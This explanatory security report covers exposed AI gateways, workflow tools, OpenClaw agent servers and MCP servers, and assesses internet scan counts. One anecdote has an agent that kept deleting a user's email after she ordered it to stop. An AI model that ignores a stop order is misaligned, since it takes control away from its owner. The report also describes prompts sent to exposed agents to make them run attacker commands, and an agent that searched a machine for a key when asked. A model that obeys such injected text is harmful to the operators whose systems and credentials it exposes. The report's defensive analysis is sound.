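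Administrators can still make LiteLLM start programs by adding a tool, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a design choice. The security firm Obsidian used this ability to take control of a gateway running version 1.88.0, which came well after the fix. Ray also lets users start programs by design, but its ordinary users need to run code, unlike LiteLLM's. GitHub's advisory suggested that operators who could not upgrade immediately block the test's two paths at a proxy, which would not have affected applications that only sent prompts.

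### What attackers did with a gateway

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins reconstructed from activity records on the affected systems. The targets were a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server (which helps models answer questions from a company's documents), and a Kestra server (which runs workflows). These three cases show what attackers do after they get in, but not how often they succeed.

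Microsoft thinks the attackers probably entered the LiteLLM gateway through the connection test and the Starlette flaw. They first searched the running program's settings for provider keys, the master key and database passwords. They then installed programs disguised as ordinary Linux services, prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and removed other criminals' miners. They used a stolen database password to copy model settings and virtual keys from the gateway's database. They also added their own SSH key, which could have let them return after the operator updated LiteLLM.

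On the RAGFlow server, the attackers changed the application so that it sent them each provider key as someone entered it. An operator who replaced the stolen keys without finding the altered code would have given the attackers the new keys too.

Shriki reports Wiz's finding that an attacker could enter 9.6% of 3,074 public LiteLLM servers, or about 295, without any such flaw, because they either had no login or accepted a well-known default master key. LiteLLM's multi-region guide uses that key in an example administrator request, so some operators may have copied it. Until a fix in 2026, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator if no login was configured. The 9.6% is still much lower than the roughly 80% that Hou and colleagues found for Ollama.

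Administrator access to LiteLLM is enough to take over the machine. Shriki found that a custom check could run code with full system rights, which LiteLLM's developers have since fixed. Administrators can also create routes that forward requests to any address, including internal ones that return the machine's cloud credentials. The developers do not consider this a flaw and have not changed it.

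The same research found a flaw that separating the interfaces would not have fixed. LiteLLM let people use tools with login tokens from other services, such as GitHub. It treated any unknown token as one from those services and let the caller in. Any invented token therefore worked, and Wiz confirmed the problem on hundreds of public gateways. A stranger's access then depended on which tools the operator had made available to all users. Agents need to reach this part of the gateway, so the operator would have had to keep the whole gateway on a private network or put an authenticating proxy in front of it.

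Over 90 days, Wiz's decoys recorded attackers using several of these weaknesses. One attacker submitted a fake tool, which installed a miner and then gave the connection test the correct response, so the test appeared to succeed. Others looked for the master key in LiteLLM's memory because it was not in a file on disk. This required knowledge of LiteLLM's internals, as did the credential-stealing program that InferD's decoy captured. Wiz exposed the decoys deliberately, so their recordings show attackers' methods but not the number of victims.

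### Why a workflow tool needs incoming messages

A webhook is a web address that one service sends a message to when something happens. Suppose a shop uses n8n to handle orders. When a customer pays, the payment company sends a message to a webhook on the shop's n8n server. n8n then looks up the order, uses a model to draft a confirmation and emails it to the customer. The payment company's computers are outside the shop's network, so the webhook must be reachable from outside.

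The shop could avoid incoming connections by having n8n check with the payment company for new orders every few minutes. This causes delays, uses up the shop's request allowance and works only if the payment company supports it.

The payment company does not need access to the n8n editor, where staff build workflows and enter passwords for other systems. n8n puts webhooks under their own path, so a proxy can publish that path and block everything else. n8n uses a separate path for testing unfinished workflows, and if the proxy blocks it, staff cannot try out a new workflow with real messages from outside.

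Wiz lists n8n and the agent-building tool Langflow among programs that, in the first half of 2026, had critical flaws attackers could exploit without logging in. The Kestra break-in shows in more detail how control of a workflow tool becomes control of a server. Microsoft concluded that attackers used a flaw, CVE-2026-49869, to bypass Kestra's login. They created a workflow that ran their commands, as Kestra workflows ordinarily can. Kestra had access to the connection that controls Docker, so the attackers could also read the settings of other containers on the machine, including any keys in them. They installed a miner and later returned to collect more data.

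Exposing only Kestra's webhook path would probably have stopped this attack. Outside services could still have started existing workflows, but the attackers could not have reached the functions for creating a new one. The proxy and Kestra would have to interpret URLs the same way, because a mismatch can let through a request for a blocked path.

A narrow public path gives less protection when the workflow contains an AI agent. Wiz's decoys for the agent tools LangChain and Flowise, the chat interface Open WebUI and the workflow tool Node-RED received requests that apparently told an agent to run a command. If the command worked, the machine contacted an address the attacker was watching. Successful attacks installed a cryptocurrency miner on the Node-RED system. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred the method from the programs that ran.

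The same text could arrive through a webhook. Many services sign their messages so that the recipient can reject forgeries, but a genuine message may still contain a stranger's text, such as a customer's complaint. If an agent reads that text and can run commands, the operator needs to remove or restrict those commands, because hiding the editor doesn't stop the text from reaching the agent.

### Attacks that arrived in a software package

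Two of LiteLLM's most widespread incidents in 2026 did not require anyone to expose a gateway. In March, attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says these versions searched the computer for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the packages may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, a figure that measures possible exposure rather than confirmed theft.

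Another altered LiteLLM package, version 1.107.0, was on PyPI for about two hours on 21 October, and Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Its code ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program didn't use LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models the accounts could access.

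This second attack began with LiteLLM's own orchestration server, which ran coding agents. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to 27 May, when staff accidentally published a file containing the server's master key. They removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the server and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The token gave full rights over all of LiteLLM's code, although the agents only needed permission to propose changes.

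Normally, an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office must approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

| Incident | How the attackers got in | Would blocking outside connections have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway, reported by Microsoft | Probably through flaws in the exposed gateway | Yes |
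| RAGFlow server, reported by Microsoft | Through the exposed application; exact flaw unknown | Yes |
| Kestra server, reported by Microsoft | By bypassing the login | Yes |
| LiteLLM users, March 2026 | Altered package | No |
| LiteLLM's own agent server, October 2026 | Leaked master key | Probably, because the key alone would not have given access |
| LiteLLM users, October 2026 | Altered package | No |

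Limiting a gateway's outbound connections to its model providers could have kept stolen credentials from leaving it. Such limits are harder to apply to developers' laptops and build machines, which download from many places. Wiz recommends waiting 24 hours before installing a new package, a delay that would have avoided the October release. The same rule also delays security fixes, so operators need a way to make exceptions.

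### The price of two addresses

LiteLLM normally runs as one program that handles prompts, administration and the dashboard. LiteLLM's *Deploy to Cloud (AWS, GCP, Azure)* calls this the simplest arrangement to operate. *Announcing Componentized Deployments* (Kortam, May 2026) introduced an experimental version for Kubernetes that divides the work among three services.

The reason was reliability. At one company, someone opened a report covering two years of use, and the calculation kept the gateway so busy that it missed its health check. Kubernetes then shut it down, interrupting the prompts it was serving. With separate services, a slow report can stop only the management service. Operators who aren't particularly worried about attackers therefore still have a reason to accept the extra work.

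Running separate services does not make the control interface private. Kortam's configuration can put all three behind one address. Prompts then go to the gateway and any path without its own rule goes to the management service, so publishing that address also exposes the control interface. The UK Ministry of Justice goes further with its LiteLLM gateway by giving administrative traffic a separate hostname with its own list of permitted callers and blocking operational functions that the public does not need.

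Each address needs a name, a certificate and monitoring. Administrators who work from home and developers who create their own keys on the dashboard need a private route to the second address. The operator must also write routing rules and check them at every upgrade. If the proxy admits only listed paths and a new version moves one, applications that use that path fail until someone corrects the rule. If the proxy instead blocks only known control paths, a new or renamed one is public until someone notices. Admitting only listed paths causes more interruptions, but users report those quickly, while an exposed control path may go unreported.

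Managing separate keys adds further work. Microsoft recommends giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit instead of sharing a master key. Someone has to issue those keys, replace any that leak and update applications that still use the master key. LiteLLM includes controls for private routes and permitted IP addresses only in its paid enterprise version, so users of the free version have to set those restrictions in a proxy or firewall.

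The split also leaves secrets on the public side. In LiteLLM's multi-region guide, the servers that answer prompts have the same master key and database as the administrative server. An attacker who takes over one of these public servers through a flaw in the request interface can read both. Microsoft advises operators to keep provider keys in a separate secret store, limit the gateway's database permissions and allow outgoing connections only to necessary services.

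LiteLLM could make the split its default by serving control functions only on loopback and letting the operator choose the address that accepts prompts. Applications would continue to work, but administrators would have to set up a private route before they could open the dashboard from another computer. This would affect far fewer people than if Ollama began to require a key, which would cut off access from users' phones and chat pages.

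## OpenClaw: a personal agent server that trusts local connections

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can answer email, manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands. By default, its control page listens only on loopback, which would also suit LiteLLM's administrative functions. In early 2026, researchers still found tens of thousands of OpenClaw servers on the public internet. Most required a login, but some let strangers in because OpenClaw trusted connections from its own machine and a proxy had made outside connections look local.

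### What the gateway controls and why people open it

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the agent in November 2025, and it first became popular as Clawdbot. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and it became OpenClaw by the end of that week. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, Willison (2026) found two earlier names, Warelay and CLAWDIS, in the project's code history. The names matter for the exposure counts because some scans identified servers by the title of their control page.

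OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects the chat apps, the model and the agent's tools. It accepts connections for both prompts and the control page on port 18789. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that a shared token or password that can send a prompt also gives full control of the gateway. Unlike LiteLLM, OpenClaw therefore doesn't let an operator give a colleague's program a token that only allows prompts. The maintainers recommend a separate gateway for each group of people who don't trust one another.

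Owners can talk to the agent from a phone through a chat app, but they may also want to use the control page when away from home. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, messaged the agent ordering it to stop deleting her email. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Other owners put OpenClaw on a rented server, which keeps running when their laptop is closed. The server has no screen attached, so they need a way to reach a page that listens on loopback from another machine. OpenClaw's documentation recommended an SSH tunnel, and a private network such as Tailscale also works. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security firm Bitsight, that many people rented a cheap server, as online influencers advised, and simply opened the page to the internet.

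During installation, users chose whether OpenClaw would listen on loopback, on all interfaces or through Tailscale. Those who chose all interfaces then got an error in their browser, because the control page could not create a device identity over an unencrypted connection. This identity is a key that distinguishes one phone or laptop from another. The error message suggested Tailscale but also named a setting that turned off the device check. Cruz found that some users changed that setting and others put a proxy in front of OpenClaw on the same machine. The proxy took more work and could leave the server with no login.

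### How a proxy makes a stranger look local

The weakness came from four steps, each of them ordinary:

1. OpenClaw listens on loopback and exempts loopback connections from the login, on the assumption that only the owner can make them.
2. The owner installs a proxy, such as nginx, on the same machine and opens the proxy to the internet.
3. A stranger connects to the proxy. That connection ends there, and the proxy opens a second connection to OpenClaw to pass the request on.
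4. The second connection starts on the machine itself, so its source address is 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw treats the stranger as the owner.

Bitdefender, another security firm, says that OpenClaw automatically approved connections from the internet as a result. Neither program had malfunctioned, and the bind address still looked safe, as in Ollama's proxy examples.

The exemption let owners use an agent on their own laptop without logging in. That seems reasonable on a computer with one user and no proxy, but it still leaves the agent open to attacks through the browser, as Ray was. MITRE (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let a malicious web page reach the local gateway after a single click.

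### Forwarded addresses and how to forge them

The usual fix is a forwarded-address header, most often X-Forwarded-For. The proxy writes the original caller's address into this request header, and the server uses that address instead of the proxy's. The server then treats a request from the internet as remote even though it arrived over loopback.

Any caller can write a header, however. If a server accepts the header from everyone, a stranger can claim to be calling from 127.0.0.1 and regain the exemption. The server must therefore accept it only from proxies that the operator has listed. Hammouchi and Lenzini follow this rule in their decoy server, which also imitates OpenClaw's loopback weakness. The decoy accepts a forwarded address only from their own proxy on the same machine, because a forged one would corrupt their record of who had attacked.

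The proxy must also discard any address that the caller supplied. Many proxy configurations add the real address to the end of the existing header, which leaves the supplied address first. A server that reads the wrong entry will then treat the supplied address as real, even though the request came through a trusted proxy. OpenClaw's documentation labels this configuration "bad" and shows operators how to overwrite the header instead.

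OpenClaw itself handled the header incorrectly until March 2026. According to GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), versions before 2026.3.22 could accept a forged loopback address as the caller's origin, which weakened later decisions about logins and rate limits. The flaw affected operators who had tried to follow the instructions by listing their trusted proxies.

Some forwarders, such as simple tunnels, may copy the connection's contents unchanged and add no header, so OpenClaw has no evidence that the caller is remote. The fix works only if the server, the proxy and the list of trusted addresses are configured consistently, and a new tunnel can break that consistency without any change to OpenClaw. Login must therefore not depend on where a connection appears to come from. If every caller needs a token, a mistake about the source address can still make the logs inaccurate or disrupt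 the limits on password guessing, but it doesn't give access to a caller without a token.

### What researchers found in early 2026

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, drew attention to the problem in late January after finding hundreds of control pages on the internet. In a news report quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), O'Reilly said that eight of the pages examined by hand had no authentication and gave full access to run commands and read settings, while the rest had "varying levels of protection". HackingPassion adds that 47 had working authentication, and that the search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, returned more than 1,800 control pages. Neither account gives the number O'Reilly examined, so the share without a login is unknown.

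According to O'Reilly, outsiders who reached an open gateway could obtain the complete configuration file, with every key and token the agent used, and months of private messages and attachments from every connected chat app. They could also send messages as the owner and change or hide the agent's replies before the owner saw them, which would make the intrusion harder to notice. MITRE adds that prompts sent through the chat page led to full administrator rights inside the container.

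An attacker could ask the agent to search for keys. Cruz tested this on Bitsight's own installation by first asking for the configuration file, which did not contain the Anthropic key. When Cruz then asked for the key, the agent ran commands, looked through files and environment variables, and found it.

Larger scans counted the servers that outsiders could reach. Censys searched for control pages with the titles the software used when it was called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and found 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most still required a token. Bitsight scanned the whole internet for port 18789 every day from 27 January to 8 February and saw more than 30,000 distinct installations, including servers that people tried for a day then deleted.

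A scan of port 18789 misses many of the servers most likely to have the loopback weakness, because a proxy usually listens on the standard web ports, 80 and 443. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found more than 17,500 installations, 98.6% of them at cloud and hosting companies. Many were on ports 80 and 443, often behind proxies. A gateway that answered directly on port 18789 received the client's real address and could require a login. Counts based on that port are therefore weak evidence of how many gateways skipped the login because of a proxy.

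The highest count came from SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, with 63% vulnerable to attack. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% were flagged as vulnerable. Neither percentage measures how many installations lacked a login. SiliconANGLE (2026), covering the same research, wrote that OpenClaw listens on all interfaces by default, but Censys and OpenClaw's maintainers both describe a loopback default. OpenClaw does now listen on all interfaces in containers.

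### What the maintainers changed

Steinberger had called OpenClaw a hobby project and warned that "most non-techies should not install this," and the installer displayed prominent warnings. Such warnings are fair for free software that is two months old, but Cruz observed that many users clicked through the installer's warnings to get the popular tool running.

The first release under the name OpenClaw, at the end of January, removed the option to run the gateway without authentication. Cruz found that the gateway still accepted the single letter "a" as a password. O'Reilly later began helping to secure the project, according to Resilient Cyber's *Hacking the OpenClaw Hype*.

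By late October 2026 OpenClaw required a login by default, and its installer created a token even for an owner who used only loopback. The source of a connection still affects whether a new device needs the owner's approval:

| How a request reaches the gateway | What the gateway does with a token login |
|---|---|
| From a program on the same machine | Requires the token, then approves a new device automatically |
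| Directly from another machine, if the operator has allowed this | Requires the token and the owner's approval of a new device |
| Through a proxy on the same machine that adds an address header but is not on the trusted list | Refuses the request |
| Through a listed proxy | Requires the token and uses the forwarded address to decide whether the device is local |
| Through a forwarder that adds no address header | Requires the token, but probably treats the device as local |

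The last row follows from the maintainers' description of how the gateway recognises a proxy. A stranger who came through such a forwarder would still need the token, but might skip the approval step. OpenClaw slows down a loopback caller after wrong guesses but never locks the caller out, so that the owner's command-line program can always log in. This makes a long token more important. The gateway refuses blank tokens and placeholders copied from published examples, and a separate security check warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

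OpenClaw will not start on any address beyond loopback until the operator has configured a login. This safeguard, which Ollama lacks, matters most in containers, where OpenClaw listens on all interfaces. OpenClaw's documentation also describes a mode without authentication for private use, but a gateway in that mode rejects requests from proxies that the operator has not configured as trusted.

The maintainers also changed the control page so that it can create a device identity over an unencrypted connection. Users no longer get the error that led people to risky workarounds, namely installing a proxy or turning off the check. The maintainers still recommend encryption, because plain HTTP exposes the token.

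These defaults create some work for legitimate users. Local programs need the token, and the owner has to approve each remote phone or laptop. Someone who puts nginx in front of a working gateway will see requests fail until they add the proxy to the trusted list and correct its headers. That failure is inconvenient, but it happens while they are changing the configuration and can still trace the error to the proxy.

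Tailscale users can connect without the token. The gateway accepts a header naming the Tailscale user only after confirming with the Tailscale program on the same machine that the forwarded address belongs to that user. This check is stronger than trusting loopback connections, but it assumes that no hostile program is running on the machine.

### Local and remote servers for the Model Context Protocol

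MCP servers, which give models access to tools, also began largely as local programs. In the simplest setup, an AI application starts the MCP server on the same computer and exchanges text with it directly, without opening a network port. Under the protocol, these servers should take any credentials from their local environment. Other servers accept requests over HTTP, so several applications or people can share them.

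Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires HTTP servers to check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request, and to refuse the request if the header is present but invalid. This guards against malicious web pages but doesn't keep out scanners, which can omit the header. *Streamable HTTP* recommends, but doesn't require, that servers listen only on loopback when running locally and authenticate every connection.

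Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) likewise makes authorization optional. A server that implements it must check an access token on every request, whatever the caller's address, and reject any token that wasn't issued for that server. This requires client programs that can complete a sign-in and a separate service to issue tokens, which is a lot to set up for someone sharing one small tool with a few colleagues.

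Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026, four days after its scans began. The probe completed the protocol's opening exchange and recorded the tools each service advertised, but did not run them. Censys sorted the services by tool name and placed 687 in a category for controlling a computer. About 90 services advertised tools with names such as "run_command". Some services were probably decoys, and others, such as weather tools, may have been public on purpose.

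One service, mac-bridge, appeared to run on a laptop. It offered a command line and clipboard access, and outsiders could reach it through a Tailscale address. A laptop behind a home router is normally unreachable from outside, so here too a second program had probably made a local tool public.

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of exposed servers gave anonymous callers a full list of tools, but only about 42% returned real data when called. A list of tools is therefore weak evidence that a server is open, since some servers may list their tools but require a login to use them.

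A change to the protocol in July 2026 will probably put more of these servers behind proxies. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that remote servers could now run behind an ordinary load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines, without keeping each user on the same machine. Every request then appears to the server to come from the load balancer's address. A developer who exempts the company's internal network from login would exempt every caller the load balancer lets through, as OpenClaw's exemption did on a single machine.

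## Internet scans: how many AI servers are exposed

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000, and differences in when they were made explain little of that range. In September 2025, the networking company Cisco found 1,139, while Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported 21,100. On 7 May 2026, ThaiCERT repeated Cyera's figure of more than 300,000. Four days later, longform.social (2026) found 25,000 to 30,000 by searching two scanning services.

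The scans' totals differ mostly because they counted different things over different lengths of time. The better-documented scans suggest that strangers could reach between 10,000 and 30,000 Ollama servers on a typical day in 2025 and 2026, and that roughly 8,000 to 12,000 were demonstrably open. Counts for other programs are less certain, and the Ray count is almost unusable.

### How a scan recognises a server

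A scanner works through internet addresses, tries to connect to one or more ports on each, and records the replies. Most people who count AI servers search an index built by a scanning company, such as Censys, Shodan or the Chinese service FOFA, rather than running their own scans. Cisco chose Shodan partly to avoid probing strangers' machines, although it then sent a test question to each server it found.

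The port number is the simplest clue to which software a server runs, but owners can change it and unrelated programs can use the same one. Cisco's list gives port 8000 for vLLM, llama.cpp and LangChain. Censys checks all 65,535 ports and found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on a port other than the default, 11434. Some used ordinary web ports, and others used seemingly random ones, perhaps because their owners hoped to hide the servers.

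A banner, the text a program sends when something connects to it, is more specific. Ollama's reads "Ollama is running". Cisco looked for the name in the banner, but also treated Uvicorn, a web server written in Python, as a sign of Ollama. Uvicorn is a doubtful clue because Ollama is built on a different web framework, gin. Some of the machines Cisco counted may have been proxies or imitations.

Searching by page title works for programs that have a web page. Hou and colleagues looked for the chat program Jan by searching for titles containing "Jan", but that search could also match a person's name or a month. They checked some of their results by hand, but only 5 of the 380 Jan services they sampled gave a usable response. A plain vLLM server has no web page at its main address, so a title search is likely to miss many of the servers that matter most.

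The last method is to send a harmless request. Cisco sent a question whose answer was 4, and Censys sent two questions to every model a server listed. An answer proves that the server runs prompts for strangers. A missing answer is harder to interpret, since the server may require a login, have no model installed or take too long to load one. Rapid7 requested only the list of models, which puts almost no load on the server.

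The security company Intruder searched for servers by hostname instead of IP address. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how the company took hostnames from public logs of the certificates issued for encrypted websites, selecting those that began with "ai." or "llm." and those typical of particular programs. This produced about two million hosts. The method could find only servers that had a hostname and a certificate, and many people running a quick test never set these up.

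Suppose a company puts Ollama behind a proxy at llm.example.com, on port 443, with a password. A search of port 11434 misses this server. Intruder's search finds it and counts it as exposed, but gets no answer to its test prompt. Censys excluded servers it knew only by name from its Ollama count, so it might miss this one too. Each result is correct, but adding or comparing them would be a mistake because the searches count different sets of servers.

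### The main counts

Two of the larger totals cover many programs. Hou and colleagues searched for 15 programs. Censys (2026) searched for 43 AI tools in July 2026 and at first reported more than 294,000 addresses. The full report in October lowered the total to 267,915, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026).

| Source | Date | What it counted | Method | Result |
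|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Services built with 15 programs | FOFA search by port, title and header | 320,102, including 155,423 for Ollama |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers | Shodan search, then a test question | 1,139, of which 214 had working models |
| Censys | September 2025 | Ollama hosts on one day | Scan of all ports, then two test questions | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys; about 1,500 answered |
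| SentinelLABS | 293 days in 2025 | Different Ollama hosts seen at any time | Repeated scans with Censys | 175,108 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Ray servers, including decoys | Count given in the *ShadowRay 2.0* report | More than 230,000 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Open Ollama servers | Continuous scan | 12,269 |
| Marr | 2026 | Ollama servers with a telling name | Certificate logs, then "Hello" | More than 5,200, of which 1,652 answered |
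| Cyera, repeated by ThaiCERT | May 2026 | Exposed Ollama servers | Estimate | More than 300,000 |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | Exposed Ollama servers | Shodan and Censys searches | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Censys, reported by Hinton | July 2026 | Servers with AI-related software | Scan of the public IPv4 internet | 267,915 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | Request for the model list | 7,675 |

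The broad totals depend on which programs count as AI. Hou and colleagues included 24,531 servers running Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code, and 4,526 running FastAPI, a general framework for web services. Many people use both for work unrelated to language models. In the Censys total, n8n accounts for 113,926 servers, or 43%, and it began as a tool for office automation. This matters less when counting servers that hold valuable passwords, because an n8n server stores them whether or not it uses a model.

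Cisco's figure is unusually low. Censys found nine times as many servers in the same month, even after removing likely decoys. Cisco's reliance on the default port cannot explain the difference, because most of those servers were on the default port too. Cisco's tool found over 1,000 servers in its first ten minutes and fewer than 140 afterwards, so it may have reached the end of the results it could retrieve from Shodan.

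### Ten months against one day

SentinelLABS's 175,108 is a running total of every host that the scans found at least once in 293 days. Of these hosts, 36% (about 63,000) appeared only once. They might be rented machines that someone tried for a day, or home computers that were briefly reachable. A home computer can also be counted several times, because home internet addresses change from time to time. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on networks that include home internet providers.

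The same study's scans recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. This equals the number of hosts online each day only if the scans recorded each host about once a day. The data fit that assumption, since about 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, produced nearly 76% of the observations, or roughly 240 each.

The daily average of 24,700 is close to the 21,100 in Censys's single-day snapshot and to longform.social's range in May 2026, so the 175,000 total and the smaller counts describe much the same population. News reports that present 175,000 as the number of servers online now overstate it about sevenfold. An attacker who wants free computing time would care more about the 23,000 persistent hosts. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that were both capable and available 87% of the time.

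Cyera's figure of more than 300,000 is about ten times longform.social's count for the same week. Cyera's figure could be that large because it is a running total or comes from an index that keeps servers after they go offline, so it is not a reliable count of the Ollama servers that attackers could reach in May 2026.

### How many let strangers in

Hou and colleagues ran tests without a login on samples from 13 of the 15 programs, aiming for a margin of error of five percentage points.

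| Program | Services found | Sampled | Gave a usable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80.47% |
| Gradio (demonstration pages for models) | 9,729 | 370 | 16.22% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 13.98% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 11.20% |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 10.20% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 2.76% |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 188 | 0.53% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 0.52% |

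Multiplying the number of services found for each program by that program's response rate gives an estimated 133,000 or so that would respond to a stranger. Ollama accounts for 94% of them. Among services running the other 12 programs, about 5% would respond. Reports that treat all 320,102 services as open therefore overstate the total by a factor of about 2.4.

A low response rate does not prove that most servers had a login, since a web page with "vLLM" in its title would also fail to respond. The single Ray Serve response is little evidence about Ray's security, because Ray Serve is the part of Ray that handles requests to models, and the ShadowRay attackers used the dashboard.

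Intruder's results support the low figure for Open WebUI. Marr found only 24 servers without a login among more than 12,000, or 0.2%, with an entirely different search method. The workflow tool Flowise had 92 open servers among more than 2,650, about 3.5%. Open WebUI requires an account by default and Ollama has no login, so exposing them has very different results. This difference is the best evidence in the scans that a vendor's default affects how many servers strangers can use.

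Estimates of the share of Ollama servers that will run a prompt vary much more. Hou and colleagues got usable responses to chat requests from 57% of their sample, Marr got answers from 31%, Cisco from 19% and Censys from about 14%. Cisco reported that the other servers it found had no model running. Those servers were still open because a stranger could have installed one. Marr sent "Hello" only to servers that listed a model, which would raise the share that answered.

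Marr compares the 31% with Cisco's result and concludes that the problem is growing. But the two studies used different methods to find servers and different denominators, so the comparison can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

### Decoys and catch-all hosts

Researchers can mistake decoy servers for real ones, just as attackers do. Censys has the best estimate of how much this matters for Ollama. A machine that appears to run Ollama alongside dozens of unrelated programs is probably a decoy. Over half of the 21,100 hosts in the Censys snapshot were in one Amazon network, and more than 70% of the hosts it examined there offered 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, the next largest network, no host offered more than 26.

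Censys therefore removed every host with more than 45 services, which cut the total from 21,100 to about 10,600. The rule is crude because it keeps a decoy that imitates only Ollama and could discard a real server behind equipment that accepts connections on many ports. Still, the drop suggests that decoys made up about half of what a simple search would have counted.

SentinelLABS, which also used Censys data, describes no such filter. Decoys usually stay online for months, so they could make up a larger share of its 23,000 persistent hosts than of the short-lived ones. Decoys also make other figures for Amazon less reliable. Hou and colleagues found 88,257 services there and attributed the concentration to cheap, convenient hosting. Some of the 1,686 open Ollama servers that LeakIX counted at AWS may have been run by security researchers, which makes the count weaker evidence that ordinary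 operators opened a cloud firewall on purpose.

Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single domain name, all at two addresses, and two other domains with thousands of services each. The services appeared to be programs such as ComfyUI, Jan and vLLM in their default configurations. Hou and colleagues concluded that someone was using prebuilt containers or automated hosting, and that fixing a few such domains could reduce exposure on a large scale.

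Real hosting on that scale would mean about 3,100 AI services at each address. A catch-all host, which is a web server configured to accept any name under a domain, seems at least as likely. On such a host, a.example.com and b.example.com lead to the same machine, but FOFA indexes domain names as well as addresses and could list each name as another service. A decoy that shows a different program's page on each port or name would leave a similar record. If either explanation is correct, there are few real servers to fix.

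In the Ollama sample, about 75% of the servers returned their list of models, but only 2% returned their version number. Neither request needs a model or a key, so an ordinary open server should answer both. Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had restricted the version request as a precaution, but this seems unlikely because the same operators left model downloads open to anyone. A decoy that imitates only the best-known requests would also produce this pattern, and so would a fault in the probe.

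The number of unencrypted services is another check on the 155,423 servers that Hou and colleagues attribute to Ollama. Ollama itself sends unencrypted traffic, normally on port 11434, where they report just over 32,000 unencrypted services. That is much closer to the daily counts from other scans. Proxies that add encryption could account for part of the difference of more than 120,000 servers, but probably not all of it.

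The counts for Ray vary even more, from Censys's 315 hosts in March 2024 to more than 230,000 about 20 months later. Ray did become more popular, but a rise of more than 700 times is hard to believe. A filter like the one Censys used for Ollama would help separate real clusters from the decoys in the later figure.

Scans also miss real servers. Censys's totals cover IPv4, but servers can be exposed over IPv6 too, which Cornelißen advises owners to check. A server may block known scanners or be online only between scans. These omissions are difficult to measure, so a count is inexact even without decoys.

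### Is exposure growing?

Growth estimates are reliable only if the two scans being compared are similar. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) compares about 25,000 servers in April 2026 with Cisco's 1,139 in September 2025 and reports a 22-fold increase. If the article had used Censys's unfiltered count from the same month as Cisco's, the increase would have been about 18%.

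The counts for Germany show how misleading such comparisons can be. Cisco's percentages imply about 100 exposed Ollama servers there in September 2025. LeakIX found 1,364 in February 2026, AI Productivity reports 3,550 in April, and Rapid7 found 1,306 in November. These figures are not good evidence that German operators exposed thousands of servers in spring and secured most of them by autumn.

Censys's count of 43 tools is better evidence, because one company counted the same tools at two dates. The count rose 63%, from 164,088 servers in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The preview had shown a rise of just over 60%, from about 183,000 to more than 294,000. Hinton doesn't explain why the revised totals are lower, but the growth rate is more credible because the revision hardly changed it.

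Part of that growth comes from OpenClaw, which did not exist at the start of the period. It appeared in November 2025 and by July 2026 was the second most exposed product in the Censys count. It had fewer than half as many servers as n8n, so at most about 57,000, which means it could account for over half of the 104,000 servers added. Older programs also grew, with LiteLLM servers increasing by 97% and Langflow servers by 169%.

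The number of exposed Ollama servers may not have followed the same trend. Daily counts of exposed servers stayed between about 21,000 and 30,000 from 2025 to May 2026. The two counts of open servers fell from 12,269 in February 2026 to 7,675 in November, but LeakIX and Rapid7 used different scanners and may have treated decoys differently, so the number of open Ollama servers could have fallen or stayed roughly level. These figures provide little support for the explosive growth reported in headlines.

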